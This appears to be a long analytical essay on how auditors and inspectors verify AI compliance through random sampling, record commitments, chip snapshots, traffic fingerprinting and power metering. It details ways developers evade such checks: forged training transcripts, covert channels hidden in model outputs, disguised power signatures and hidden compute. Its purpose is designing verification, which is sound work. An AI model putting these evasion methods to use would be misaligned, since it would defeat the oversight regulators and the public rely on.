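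Outside auditors usually have no access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public data as a substitute. Williams and colleagues tested this by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, replaying WildChat was right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is useful for a rough comparison between providers but too imprecise to certify that a violation rate is below a limit. Nobody has yet validated the approach for agents.

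Test prompts are still needed for rare and dangerous situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and adversarial audits that search for failures. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a measure of evaluation awareness with every safety result. An auditor could go further and run part of the test on matched cases from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, to estimate how much the violation rate differs between test prompts and real use, and in which direction.

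## Missing and altered records

An auditor who samples records of real use instead of test prompts usually relies on the audited party to maintain those records. That party can hide violations by leaving them off the list the auditor samples from, or by altering the records after the auditor selects them.

A larger sample can't correct for missing records. Suppose the credit provider made 1,000 unlawful decisions among 100,000 and never logged 900 of them. The log then has 99,100 entries, of which 100 are unlawful. A random sample of 300 entries has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one violation, compared with 95 percent if the log were complete. An auditor who read every entry would eliminate sampling error but still find only 100 violations and report a rate of about 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate.

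### Four ways to keep violations out

The simplest way for the audited party to cheat is to leave a case unrecorded. But a gap in a log does not prove cheating, since honest parties lose records too.

An audited party can also define cases as out of scope. For example, a lender might use a program to reject some applications before they reach the main AI system, claim that this program makes no "decisions", and leave those rejections off the list.

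If a rule applies only above a certain size, a party can avoid it by splitting one large case into several small ones. A developer might declare one long training run as several shorter runs, each below the reporting threshold. An auditor who samples from the list of large runs will never see the long run.

Finally, a party can edit records after the auditor has selected them, which takes the least effort. In the credit audit, the provider then has to falsify only about three of the 300 selected files. If it acts before it knows the selection, it must falsify about 983 of the 1,000 to have a 95 percent chance that the sample looks clean.

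*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) showed that a provider who chooses which records to publish can pick a subset that looks fair and is very hard to distinguish from a random sample.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much a definition can leave out. Employers may use an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

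According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets the score overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore apply to one employer and not to another that uses the same software. An employer that gives the score 40 percent of the weight and a recruiter's rating 60 percent can argue that it is exempt. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and it offers no formal way to challenge their decision.

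In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the study, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may still have been looking for an auditor, or posted the report where the students couldn't find it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They could measure how many employers had posted audits, but they could not have calculated the violation rate even by searching ten times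 as many websites, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

The published audits are probably also a favourable selection. They report impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but publishing a low one could invite a lawsuit. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the search began, one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though Wright and colleagues could not establish why.

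Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. The audits also left out some applicants, because employers often don't know an applicant's sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. If another 500 applicants of unknown sex were all women, and the tool selected 50 of them, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

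Auditors may legally leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. The reports that Wright and colleagues read omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur note that the rules do not specify how the auditor gains access to the tool or what evidence to collect. An employer may therefore have considerable influence over which records the auditor receives.

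### What the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a critical assessment of DCWP's enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

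Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed the 32 companies as employers that had already published audits. The second review is therefore good evidence that DCWP's checks had low sensitivity, but it is no evidence about employers that published nothing.

DCWP replied that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to find such evidence because it read only the audits of employers that had come forward. Complaints were not a reliable substitute, since 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement lawful but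 rarely used. DCWP accepted most of the recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations by means other than complaints.

That may change under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases.

### Choosing when, what and whom to report

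Regular audits don't remove the problem if the company still controls its reports. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models such audits as a game of 12 rounds. In each round, an AI system has a true fairness score between 0 and 1. The company reports a score and the number of cases behind it, either 1,000 or 100. The auditor checks some rounds, learns the true score in each, and flags the report if the two scores differ by more than chance would explain. The company knows the schedule of checks from the start.

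If m is the reported score and n the reported number of cases, the auditor tolerates a difference of up to

1.96 √(m(1 − m)/n).

At a score of 0.5, the 95% margin of error is 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100. The auditor therefore flags a company that overstates its score by 0.05 if the score is based on 1,000 cases, but not if it is based on 100.

Burnat and Davidson simulated five ways of gaming the reports and five audit policies, with 30 runs for each combination they tested. They based the settings on published studies of the database where platforms report content moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, but used no real records from it.

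| What the company does | Result |
|---|---|
| Always overstates the score by 0.05 | Every policy flags it at the first check |
| Reports the best of five estimates | Checks every third round usually flag it early |
| Reports figures that are two rounds old | Checks every third round flag it late or not at all |
| Reports only 100 cases and overstates the score by 0.05 | Four policies never flag it, but a minimum of 500 cases does so at the first check |
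| Overstates the score only in rounds without a scheduled check | No policy flags it |

The minimum of 500 cases exposed the small sample but did not restore the people excluded from it. Burnat and Davidson measured the harm to those people separately and found that it was the same under all five policies. A fixed minimum would also flag an honest company that has fewer than 500 cases.

The simulation shows what companies could do under the rules but does not measure how often they do it. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that the small sample's success follows directly from the formula. That success also depends on the auditor judging each round separately. An auditor who averaged the differences from four checks would tolerate an average of at most 0.049, even with 100 cases per round, because chance errors partly cancel out. A constant overstatement of 0.05 would just exceed that limit.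 Burnat and Davidson also expect that a company could no longer be sure of passing if the auditor kept the chosen rounds secret, but they did not test this.

### Securing the records before the draw

A more thorough remedy takes away the company's choice of which cases to report. It has five steps, and the order matters:

1. The regulator defines the cases and who must record them.
2. The provider commits to all its records.
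3. The auditor draws the sample using a public random number that nobody could have known before the commitment.
4. The provider opens the selected records, and the auditor checks them against the commitment.
5. The auditor compares the number of records with an independent total.

The definition of the audit's scope should depend on facts outsiders can observe. In the credit audit, it could cover every application the lender received, whether or not the AI system handled it. To prevent the audited party from splitting one case into several, the definition should state when linked cases count as one, for instance when one training run continues from the result of another.

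For hiring, the city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed declaration that the law does not apply to it. Failing to file would then itself be a violation, and DCWP could sample the declarations. If 5 percent of them were false, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false declaration. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central repository of audits, so nobody has to search employers' websites for them.

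The regulator also has to require the audited party to keep records. Draft rules in Illinois would make employers keep records of their use of AI in employment decisions for four years, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). WilmerHale reports that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has proposed that companies log every covered conversation between a customer and a service chatbot.

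The provider commits to its records using a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two records that give the same string. To build a hash tree, the provider adds a random number to each record and hashes the result. It then joins the strings in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string, called the root, remains. For 100,000 records this takes 17 rounds of pairing. The provider gives the auditor the root and the number of records.

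The random numbers keep the records confidential. Without them, someone who knew the rest of an applicant's record could hash one version with an approval and one with a rejection, and see which string appeared in the tree.

After the commitment is introduced, a provider that wants to cheat has to falsify nearly all the unlawful decisions in advance, instead of just three files. The provider should commit often, perhaps daily, because one that commits once a year has months to learn from complaints which decisions look bad and rewrite them. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying the claims of AI agents, would similarly create a chain of attestations for each job candidate as the system works. With an ordinary black-box hiring tool, an auditor has to reconstruct the scores from logs afterwards.

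Commitments would also be useful for published reports. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that new bias audits often overwrote the old ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before they had properly saved it. A commitment would have exposed any later change to a report that was still online, though it would not have recovered the missing one.

**Drawing the sample.** The random number has to come after the commitment, because a provider that knew the selection in advance could put clean records in those positions. It should come from a source that neither side controls, such as a state lottery or dice thrown in public. A published formula then turns it into 300 record numbers, so anyone can repeat the calculation. This would rule out the kind of selection the prosecutor alleged in Cuyahoga County. It also protects an honest provider from an auditor who wants to single out awkward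 cases.

If the selection were calculated from the root itself, the provider could keep changing the random numbers in its records, getting a new root and a different sample each time, until a sample contained no unlawful decisions. When 1 percent of decisions are unlawful, about one sample in twenty contains none, so the provider would need about 20 attempts on average, which a computer could make in seconds.

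For each selected decision, the provider hands over the record, its random number and up to 17 other strings from the tree. The auditor can use these to recalculate the root. If the result matches, the record is the one the provider committed to. If the provider cannot produce a matching record, the auditor should count the case as a violation. The other 99,700 records remain confidential.

A matching root proves that the record has not changed since the commitment, but not that it was true to begin with. If the provider logged a false reason for rejecting an applicant, the record will still pass this check. To find out whether a record is true, the auditor needs outside evidence, such as the letter the applicant received.

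The root doesn't prove that the records are complete either, since a tree of 99,100 records is as valid as one of 100,000. The provider could also halve the apparent violation rate by adding 100,000 invented lawful decisions to the original 100,000.

An auditor can find out how many records are missing by comparing the provider's total with an independent one. Suppose the provider requests every applicant's credit history from a credit bureau. The bureau counts 100,000 applicants, but the provider's tree has only 99,100 records. Until the provider explains the difference, the auditor should treat the 900 missing decisions as possible violations. A clean sample of 300 normally puts the violation rate below 1 percent, which means at most about 991 unlawful decisions in the tree. Adding the missing 900 raises the limit to about 1,891, or 1.9 percent of all decisions.

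The independent total has to be accurate. If the bureau's count may be wrong by 1 percent, it cannot show whether 900 decisions are missing, and in this example those 900 are most of the violations.

Even if the totals match, the provider may have replaced 900 real decisions with invented ones. The auditor can test for this by choosing applicants at random from the bureau's list and asking the provider to open their records. If 900 of the 100,000 applicants have missing records, a sample of 332 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sampling formula works here because the provider did not write the list. Applicants could do some of this checking themselves if each decision letter came with a receipt showing that their record was in the tree.

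New York has begun to collect independent data in another field. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle claims that it had violated the city's delivery worker laws. According to WilmerHale, DoorDash must also set up a system for workers to send trip information directly to DCWP. DCWP could compare these reports with the company's records, but the reports will cover only the workers who take part. For AI training, measurements of power use and network traffic could provide an independent total.

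For Local Law 144, software vendors would probably be the best independent source. Wright and colleagues note that most employers lease their hiring tools, so vendors' customer lists would show which employers have them, though not how much weight each employer gives the scores. But the city has no regulatory power over vendors based elsewhere. The Comptroller's staff tried a cruder method, searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers and vendors that the law might cover.

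## Sampling chips and computations to verify limits on AI training

Rejected applicants can show an auditor their rejection letters, but people outside a company have no such record of a secret training run. If states agreed to limit large training runs, or a domestic regulator imposed a limit, inspectors would have to work out from the hardware what a developer had computed, without seeing the model, training data or code, which developers guard as trade secrets.

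Inspectors can't tell whether a training run is permitted just by visiting the data centre, since permitted and forbidden runs use the same chips and differ only in code and data. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 therefore lets states use the technology, and the IAEA checks what they do with it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a comparable system for AI chips. Violations are harder to contain with AI than with uranium, because anyone who holds a finished model can copy it undetectably. Inspectors who discover a forbidden run a month after it ended may be too late to stop the model from spreading.

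Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computations are what the developer claims, and that there are no undeclared computations in either known or hidden data centres. Sampling is well suited to the first task, but the second again depends on whether the sampling list is complete.

### Snapshots from random chips

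Shavit's scheme has six steps:

1. Governments keep a register of specialised AI chips and their owners.
2. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory and records a hash of them.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of the registered chips. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
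4. For each hash, the developer hands over a training transcript, also in hashed form. It covers the data in the order of use, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints.
5. A computer cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of the transcript and checks that they lead to the saved weights.
6. The cluster tests whether the run complied with the limit and reports only the answer.

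A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights, which may be millions or billions of numbers. A different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same numbers, so a single snapshot can force the developer to account for the whole run. The snapshots must come at random moments, because a developer that knew the schedule could load other weights just beforehand.

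Inspectors could read the hashes remotely if they trusted the firmware, but an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Most such attacks leave damage that a later inspection would reveal, so Shavit wants inspectors to examine some chips in person.

### How many chips to inspect

Let H be the limit on arithmetic operations in a training run, a the number of operations one chip can perform per day, and T the length of the run in days. A run of H operations needs at least d = H/(aT) chips, which is a share p = d/N of a stock of N chips.

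A chip that took part gives the run away only if it saved a snapshot. If chips save λ snapshots per day on average and inspections are t days apart, the chance that a participating chip has saved at least one is s = 1 − e^(−λt). This is the sensitivity of the check. If β is the chance of missing the run that the inspectors are prepared to accept, they have to examine at least

n = (t/T) × ln β / ln(1 − sp)

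chips at each inspection. The factor t/T appears because a long run has to survive several inspections, so each one can be smaller.

Shavit applies the formula to OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, and to projections of larger models. The figures below are for a one-year run with inspections every 30 days, a snapshot every ten days on average, and a 90 percent chance of detection. The chips are as fast as Nvidia's H100 and never idle.

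| Training run | Operations | Chips needed for a year | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 19 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projection, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projection, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
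| Projection, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | Run does not fit | 58 |

For a given run, inspectors have to examine a roughly fixed share of the stock each year, such as 0.77 percent for the projection with 280 billion parameters. The sample has to grow with the stock because the run uses a fixed number of chips, as in the example of ten diverted chips in a data centre.

Larger runs are much easier to catch. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find runs of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. That estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

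A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer. With half as many chips, each inspection is about half as likely to find one, but the run lasts through twice as many inspections. Shavit calculates that this reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and they are spread over more chips.

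The guarantee covers only training runs of at least 2H operations, so a run just above the limit of H may go undetected. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before exceeding the limit. To catch smaller excesses, or to intervene before a run reaches the limit, inspectors have to set a lower threshold and examine more chips.

### Colluding owners and unregistered chips

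Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Suppose ten owners have 100,000 chips each and contribute equally to the run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations in the table. Inspectors who examine 771 chips a year at only one of these owners have about a 21 percent chance of catching the run, instead of 90 percent. They would have to examine 771 chips a year at every owner to restore the 90 percent chance. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock, which is probably practical only for the largest runs.

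Shavit would start the register at the factory so that chips don't go missing from it. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make the kind of chips that efficient training requires. Drawing on Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Shavit suggests monitoring these plants much as inspectors monitor the production of nuclear fuel, for instance with continuous video of key machines. Each later holder would be responsible for the chips until the next one received them. The random inspections would also test the register, because an owner that had secretly sold a sampled chip could not show it to the inspectors.

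This comes too late for the hundreds of thousands of chips that manufacturers had already sold by 2023. Governments may be unable to find these chips, and many lack the necessary security features. About 3,200 H100 chips running at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in a year. Real training runs use only part of a chip's speed, so a developer would need more, but someone could plausibly hide a stock of roughly that size.

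I worry more about the size of the exemptions than about the principle of having them. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, which the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from training.

Until it can, Shavit would leave some chips unmonitored, and the guarantee would cover only the monitored ones. If an owner of 100,000 chips could exempt 5 percent of them, those 5,000 chips would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

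### Assumptions that date from 2023

Shavit assumed that the most capable models would continue to need very large training runs on specialised chips. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips, compared with 64 for a gaming card of the same period. Training a large model on gaming cards was possible, but slow and expensive. If it became cheap, developers could move to hardware that the register does not cover.

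A US executive order of 2023 temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). By Shavit's formula, inspectors could now enforce a limit of that size by examining only about 76 of every 100,000 chips a year. This advantage may not last, because faster chips and better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model requires.

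Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that some of the relevant security features were already common in chips, because they also protect against hackers. But Kimpson and colleagues write that no firmware can yet prove to an outsider what it has monitored.

Shavit suggests that developers hash the data and settings before a training run starts, to stop them from inventing a transcript that fits a snapshot. This is hard to do in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run. Developers rely on reinforcement learning far more than they did in 2023, so this problem has become more serious.

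### Re-running part of a computation

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original. Shavit builds on a cheaper method called proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the first of each pair, repeats the recorded training steps and compares the result with the second. Small differences between machines prevent an exact match, so the test is whether

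‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where W is the recorded set of weights, W′ the recomputed set and ε the tolerance.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts that passed the original test. A developer trying to evade a training limit would be even better equipped to forge one, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training run itself. But inspectors have the advantage that the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will use, and they can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

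Baker and colleagues propose having physically secured chips re-execute part of the declared work, and using power meters or similar sensors to check whether all the declared work adds up to the data centre's estimated total. They list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an unsolved problem.

Even with perfect tests, random re-execution is likely to miss rare violations, like any random sampling. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments. If the developer falsified 1,000 of them, re-running 29 random segments reveals a false one about 95 percent of the time. If it falsified only one, for instance to splice in weights from an undeclared run, the chance of finding it is 0.29 percent.

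In that case, a quick test on every segment works better. The inspectors could check that each segment starts with exactly the weights that ended the previous one, and that the weights changed by a plausible amount during the segment. Suppose this test flags a false segment half the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. The inspectors would then have a 50 percent chance of finding the single false segment by re-running about 100 flagged segments. With random selection, they would have to re-run 5,000 for the same chance. A developer that knows the test can try to design a false segment that passes it, so the inspectors still need to re-run some segments at random.

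### A working version for fine-tuning

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a spot-checking system for a smaller problem. A customer pays a cloud provider to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the customer's data. The customer never sees the weights and wants to know whether the provider did the work as agreed.

AFTUNE divides the training job into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model and a few training steps. The provider stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and gives the customer their hashes. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor) on the provider's premises recomputes them. The environment is too small to hold the whole model, but it can hold a block. Because the output of one block is the input of the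 next, the whole run is correct if every block is correct.

In Jin and colleagues' example, a provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks. A customer who checks ten blocks, or 1 percent, has about a 65 percent chance of finding a tampered block. Checking 29 blocks would raise the chance to about 95 percent.

How many blocks a provider has to alter depends on what it wants to achieve. Jin and colleagues calculate the chance of detection for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, with 2,048 training examples:

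| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5 percent, at random | 99 percent |
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5 percent, at random | 87 percent |
| Corrupts 10 percent of the training data | 20 percent, at random | 36 percent |
| Corrupts 10 percent of the training data | 10 percent, only where data enter the model | 98 percent |
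| Replaces the whole model at one step | 20 percent, at random | 87 percent |
| Alters 10 percent of the weights at one step | 50 percent, at random | 50 percent |

In the last row the provider alters a single block, so the chance of detection equals the sampling fraction. The two rows on corrupted data show how much a customer gains by knowing which blocks to check, although the job is so small that the targeted check covers most of the blocks where data enter.

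The customer should choose the blocks only after training has finished. If checks begin earlier, the provider can see which blocks the customer tends to pick and tamper only with the others.

With the system running, fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, took 11 to 28 percent longer, depending on block size. Recomputing one block took between half a minute and two minutes. Storage is a bigger burden, at 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples. At the lower rate, a job with a million examples would need about 87 terabytes. The system is still far more practical than zero-knowledge proofs, which according to Jin and colleagues can add 15 minutes to the time a model of similar size takes to produce a single token (a word or part of a word).

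AFTUNE could check a declared run under a training limit. To find undeclared runs, inspectors need measurements that don't depend on the developer's records.

### Fingerprints of network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all data that enters or leaves a data centre, because a secret training run is of little use if its results never leave. Devices on every cable would send the hashes to inspectors, while the developer kept the data. The inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show which declared computation it came from. The developer could not do this for traffic from an undeclared run.

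Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. This lets the developer confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and lets the inspectors confirm that the hashes are genuine. The device also overwrites unused fields in the data packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, to prevent anyone from hiding messages in the fields or the timing.

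Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1 percent of its records, regardless of total traffic. On a fully used link of 100 gigabits per second, however, 0.1 percent of the traffic is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about 22 hours. An operator that spread the same terabyte over a year would misreport a much smaller share, and inspectors would need about 1.3 million challenges for the same chance of detection, assuming all records were the same size.

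An operator could also hide information in the answers that an AI model gives to customers. Re-running a model does not always produce the same words, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. In a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte in under three days. They expect this channel to shrink as developers adopt software that gives exactly repeatable results. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already published such software for one of its models.

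The proposal also assumes that there is no other channel, such as a hidden radio link or a person carrying out a disk. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Recognising training by its power use

In a typical large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. When the chips answer users' requests instead, the work is irregular, so power use does not follow this regular pattern.

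Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use this difference to detect training with a meter on the facility's power supply. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or connections slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Their method splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that best follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. The technique was developed for sonar and has also been used to search for gravitational waves.

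In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With moderate drift, the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected only 23 percent. The meter only has to take two readings per second.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method, hiding up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training experiments, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

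The meter runs continuously, so false alarms add up. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period, an honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day. Even at 0.1 percent per day, it would have about a 31 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the days are independent. An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection, not a penalty. Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm.

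Measurements closer to the chips show more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe on a chip's power cables measured the current up to ten million times per second. This method distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy and worked against many, but not all, attempts at disguise. In another experiment they cite, readings from the chips' own sensors achieved 98.2 percent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. Another disadvantage of on-chip sensors is that the operator controls them.

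### What power readings cannot exclude

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a given energy reading could be consistent with a lot of hidden work, because the energy an operation uses is not fixed. It depends on the number format, the values involved and the voltage, all of which the operator controls.

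Suppose an operation in the declared work can plausibly use between r_min and r_max joules. An operator could do the work at the lowest cost, let the inspectors assume the highest, and spend the difference on hidden operations. If a hidden operation costs at least r_hid joules, and savings on cooling and other overheads free another E joules, the number of hidden operations can be as high as

((r_max − r_min) × declared operations + E) / r_hid.

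For example, if declared operations use 1.0 to 1.3 picojoules each, hidden ones use 0.6 and E is zero, the operator can hide half as many operations as it declares.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. But Nvidia's A100 chip can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so half a day of free time is enough to hide as many operations as the chip could perform in a full day at 16 bits.

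Kimpson and colleagues estimate from measurements on A100 chips that, in the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. They also found a schedule that hides at least 41 percent. If the inspectors can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts every other restriction in the study, the figure falls to 5.9 percent.

Even 5.9 percent may be too much, because in a data centre with 100,000 chips it corresponds to 5,900 chips. If the figure held for H100 chips at full speed, they could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in a year, nearly twice the threshold in the American order. Patterns in the power supply might not reveal such a run either, because the simulations of disguised training never reduced training below 20 percent of the AI workload's power. Power meters are therefore more useful for catching a data centre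 that has largely switched to undeclared training than for finding a small run alongside declared work.

### Objections and replies

Developers may fear that inspections will expose their secrets. Under most of these proposals, inspectors see only hashes and test results, and Shavit would let an owner send the sampled chips to a neutral site instead of admitting visitors. The trusted cluster is the weak point because it has to process the real data and weights. It would have no outside connection and no permanent storage, but both sides would have to believe that. A power meter is easier to accept because it reveals much less, but inspectors also learn less from it.

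States may object to foreign inspections on their territory. Shavit replies that the system depends on continuing consent, and that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties because it wanted the same assurance about American missiles. A state could still withdraw and train whatever it liked, but Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, so other states would have a warning. Baker and colleagues add that inspections could concentrate information and power, and would limit them to uses of thousands of chips over several months.

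Shavit suggests that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent, and notes that very strict verification may make states less willing to comply. AFTUNE's overhead of 11 to 28 percent is closer to the second figure. Recording every training run in as much detail as AFTUNE does seems unrealistic for now, but saving a snapshot every ten days should add far less overhead.

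The most serious objection is that the technology is not ready. AFTUNE runs on real hardware, but the other systems described here are designs, simulations or laboratory measurements. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. They point out that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need no new technology, though it is unclear how well these would work against a determined state.

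Shavit suggests that companies prepare before any treaty exists by recording hashed transcripts of their large training runs and practising chip inspections with outside groups. The transcripts are more urgent, because inspectors can check a recorded run years later but may never be able to reconstruct an unrecorded one.

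## Penalties, inspection games and the auditor's incentives

Inspectors who would catch a forbidden training run only half the time may still prevent it if the developer has enough to lose. Deterring a developer can therefore take far fewer checks than achieving a 95 percent chance of catching a violation. But if the gain from cheating is large enough relative to the penalty, no amount of checking will deter the developer.

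### Gain against penalty

As before, g is the audited party's gain from a violation and L its loss if the auditor finds out. Let q be the detection probability. A party that cares only about its expected profit will comply if

qL > g.

The detection probability therefore has to exceed g/L.

The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. Suppose this provider saves €200 million by neglecting a rule, which causes 1 percent of its model's answers to break the rule. If it expects the maximum fine, a detection probability above one third will deter it. To reach that probability, an auditor needs to sample 41 random answers (the smallest n for which 1 − 0.99^n > 1/3), compared with 299 for 95 percent detection.

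If the provider gains €700 million from the violation, the fine cannot deter it at any sample size, because the provider would pay only €600 million even if it were certain to be caught. For any provider with an annual turnover above €500 million, the fine alone cannot deter a violation worth more than 3 percent of that turnover.

A sample that deters a small violation may also fail to deter a larger one. Suppose the provider's gain grows in proportion to the violation rate:

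| Violation rate | Gain | Detection probability with 41 cases | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | €20 million | 4 percent | €24 million |
| 1 percent | €200 million | 34 percent | €203 million |
| 2 percent | €400 million | 56 percent | €338 million |
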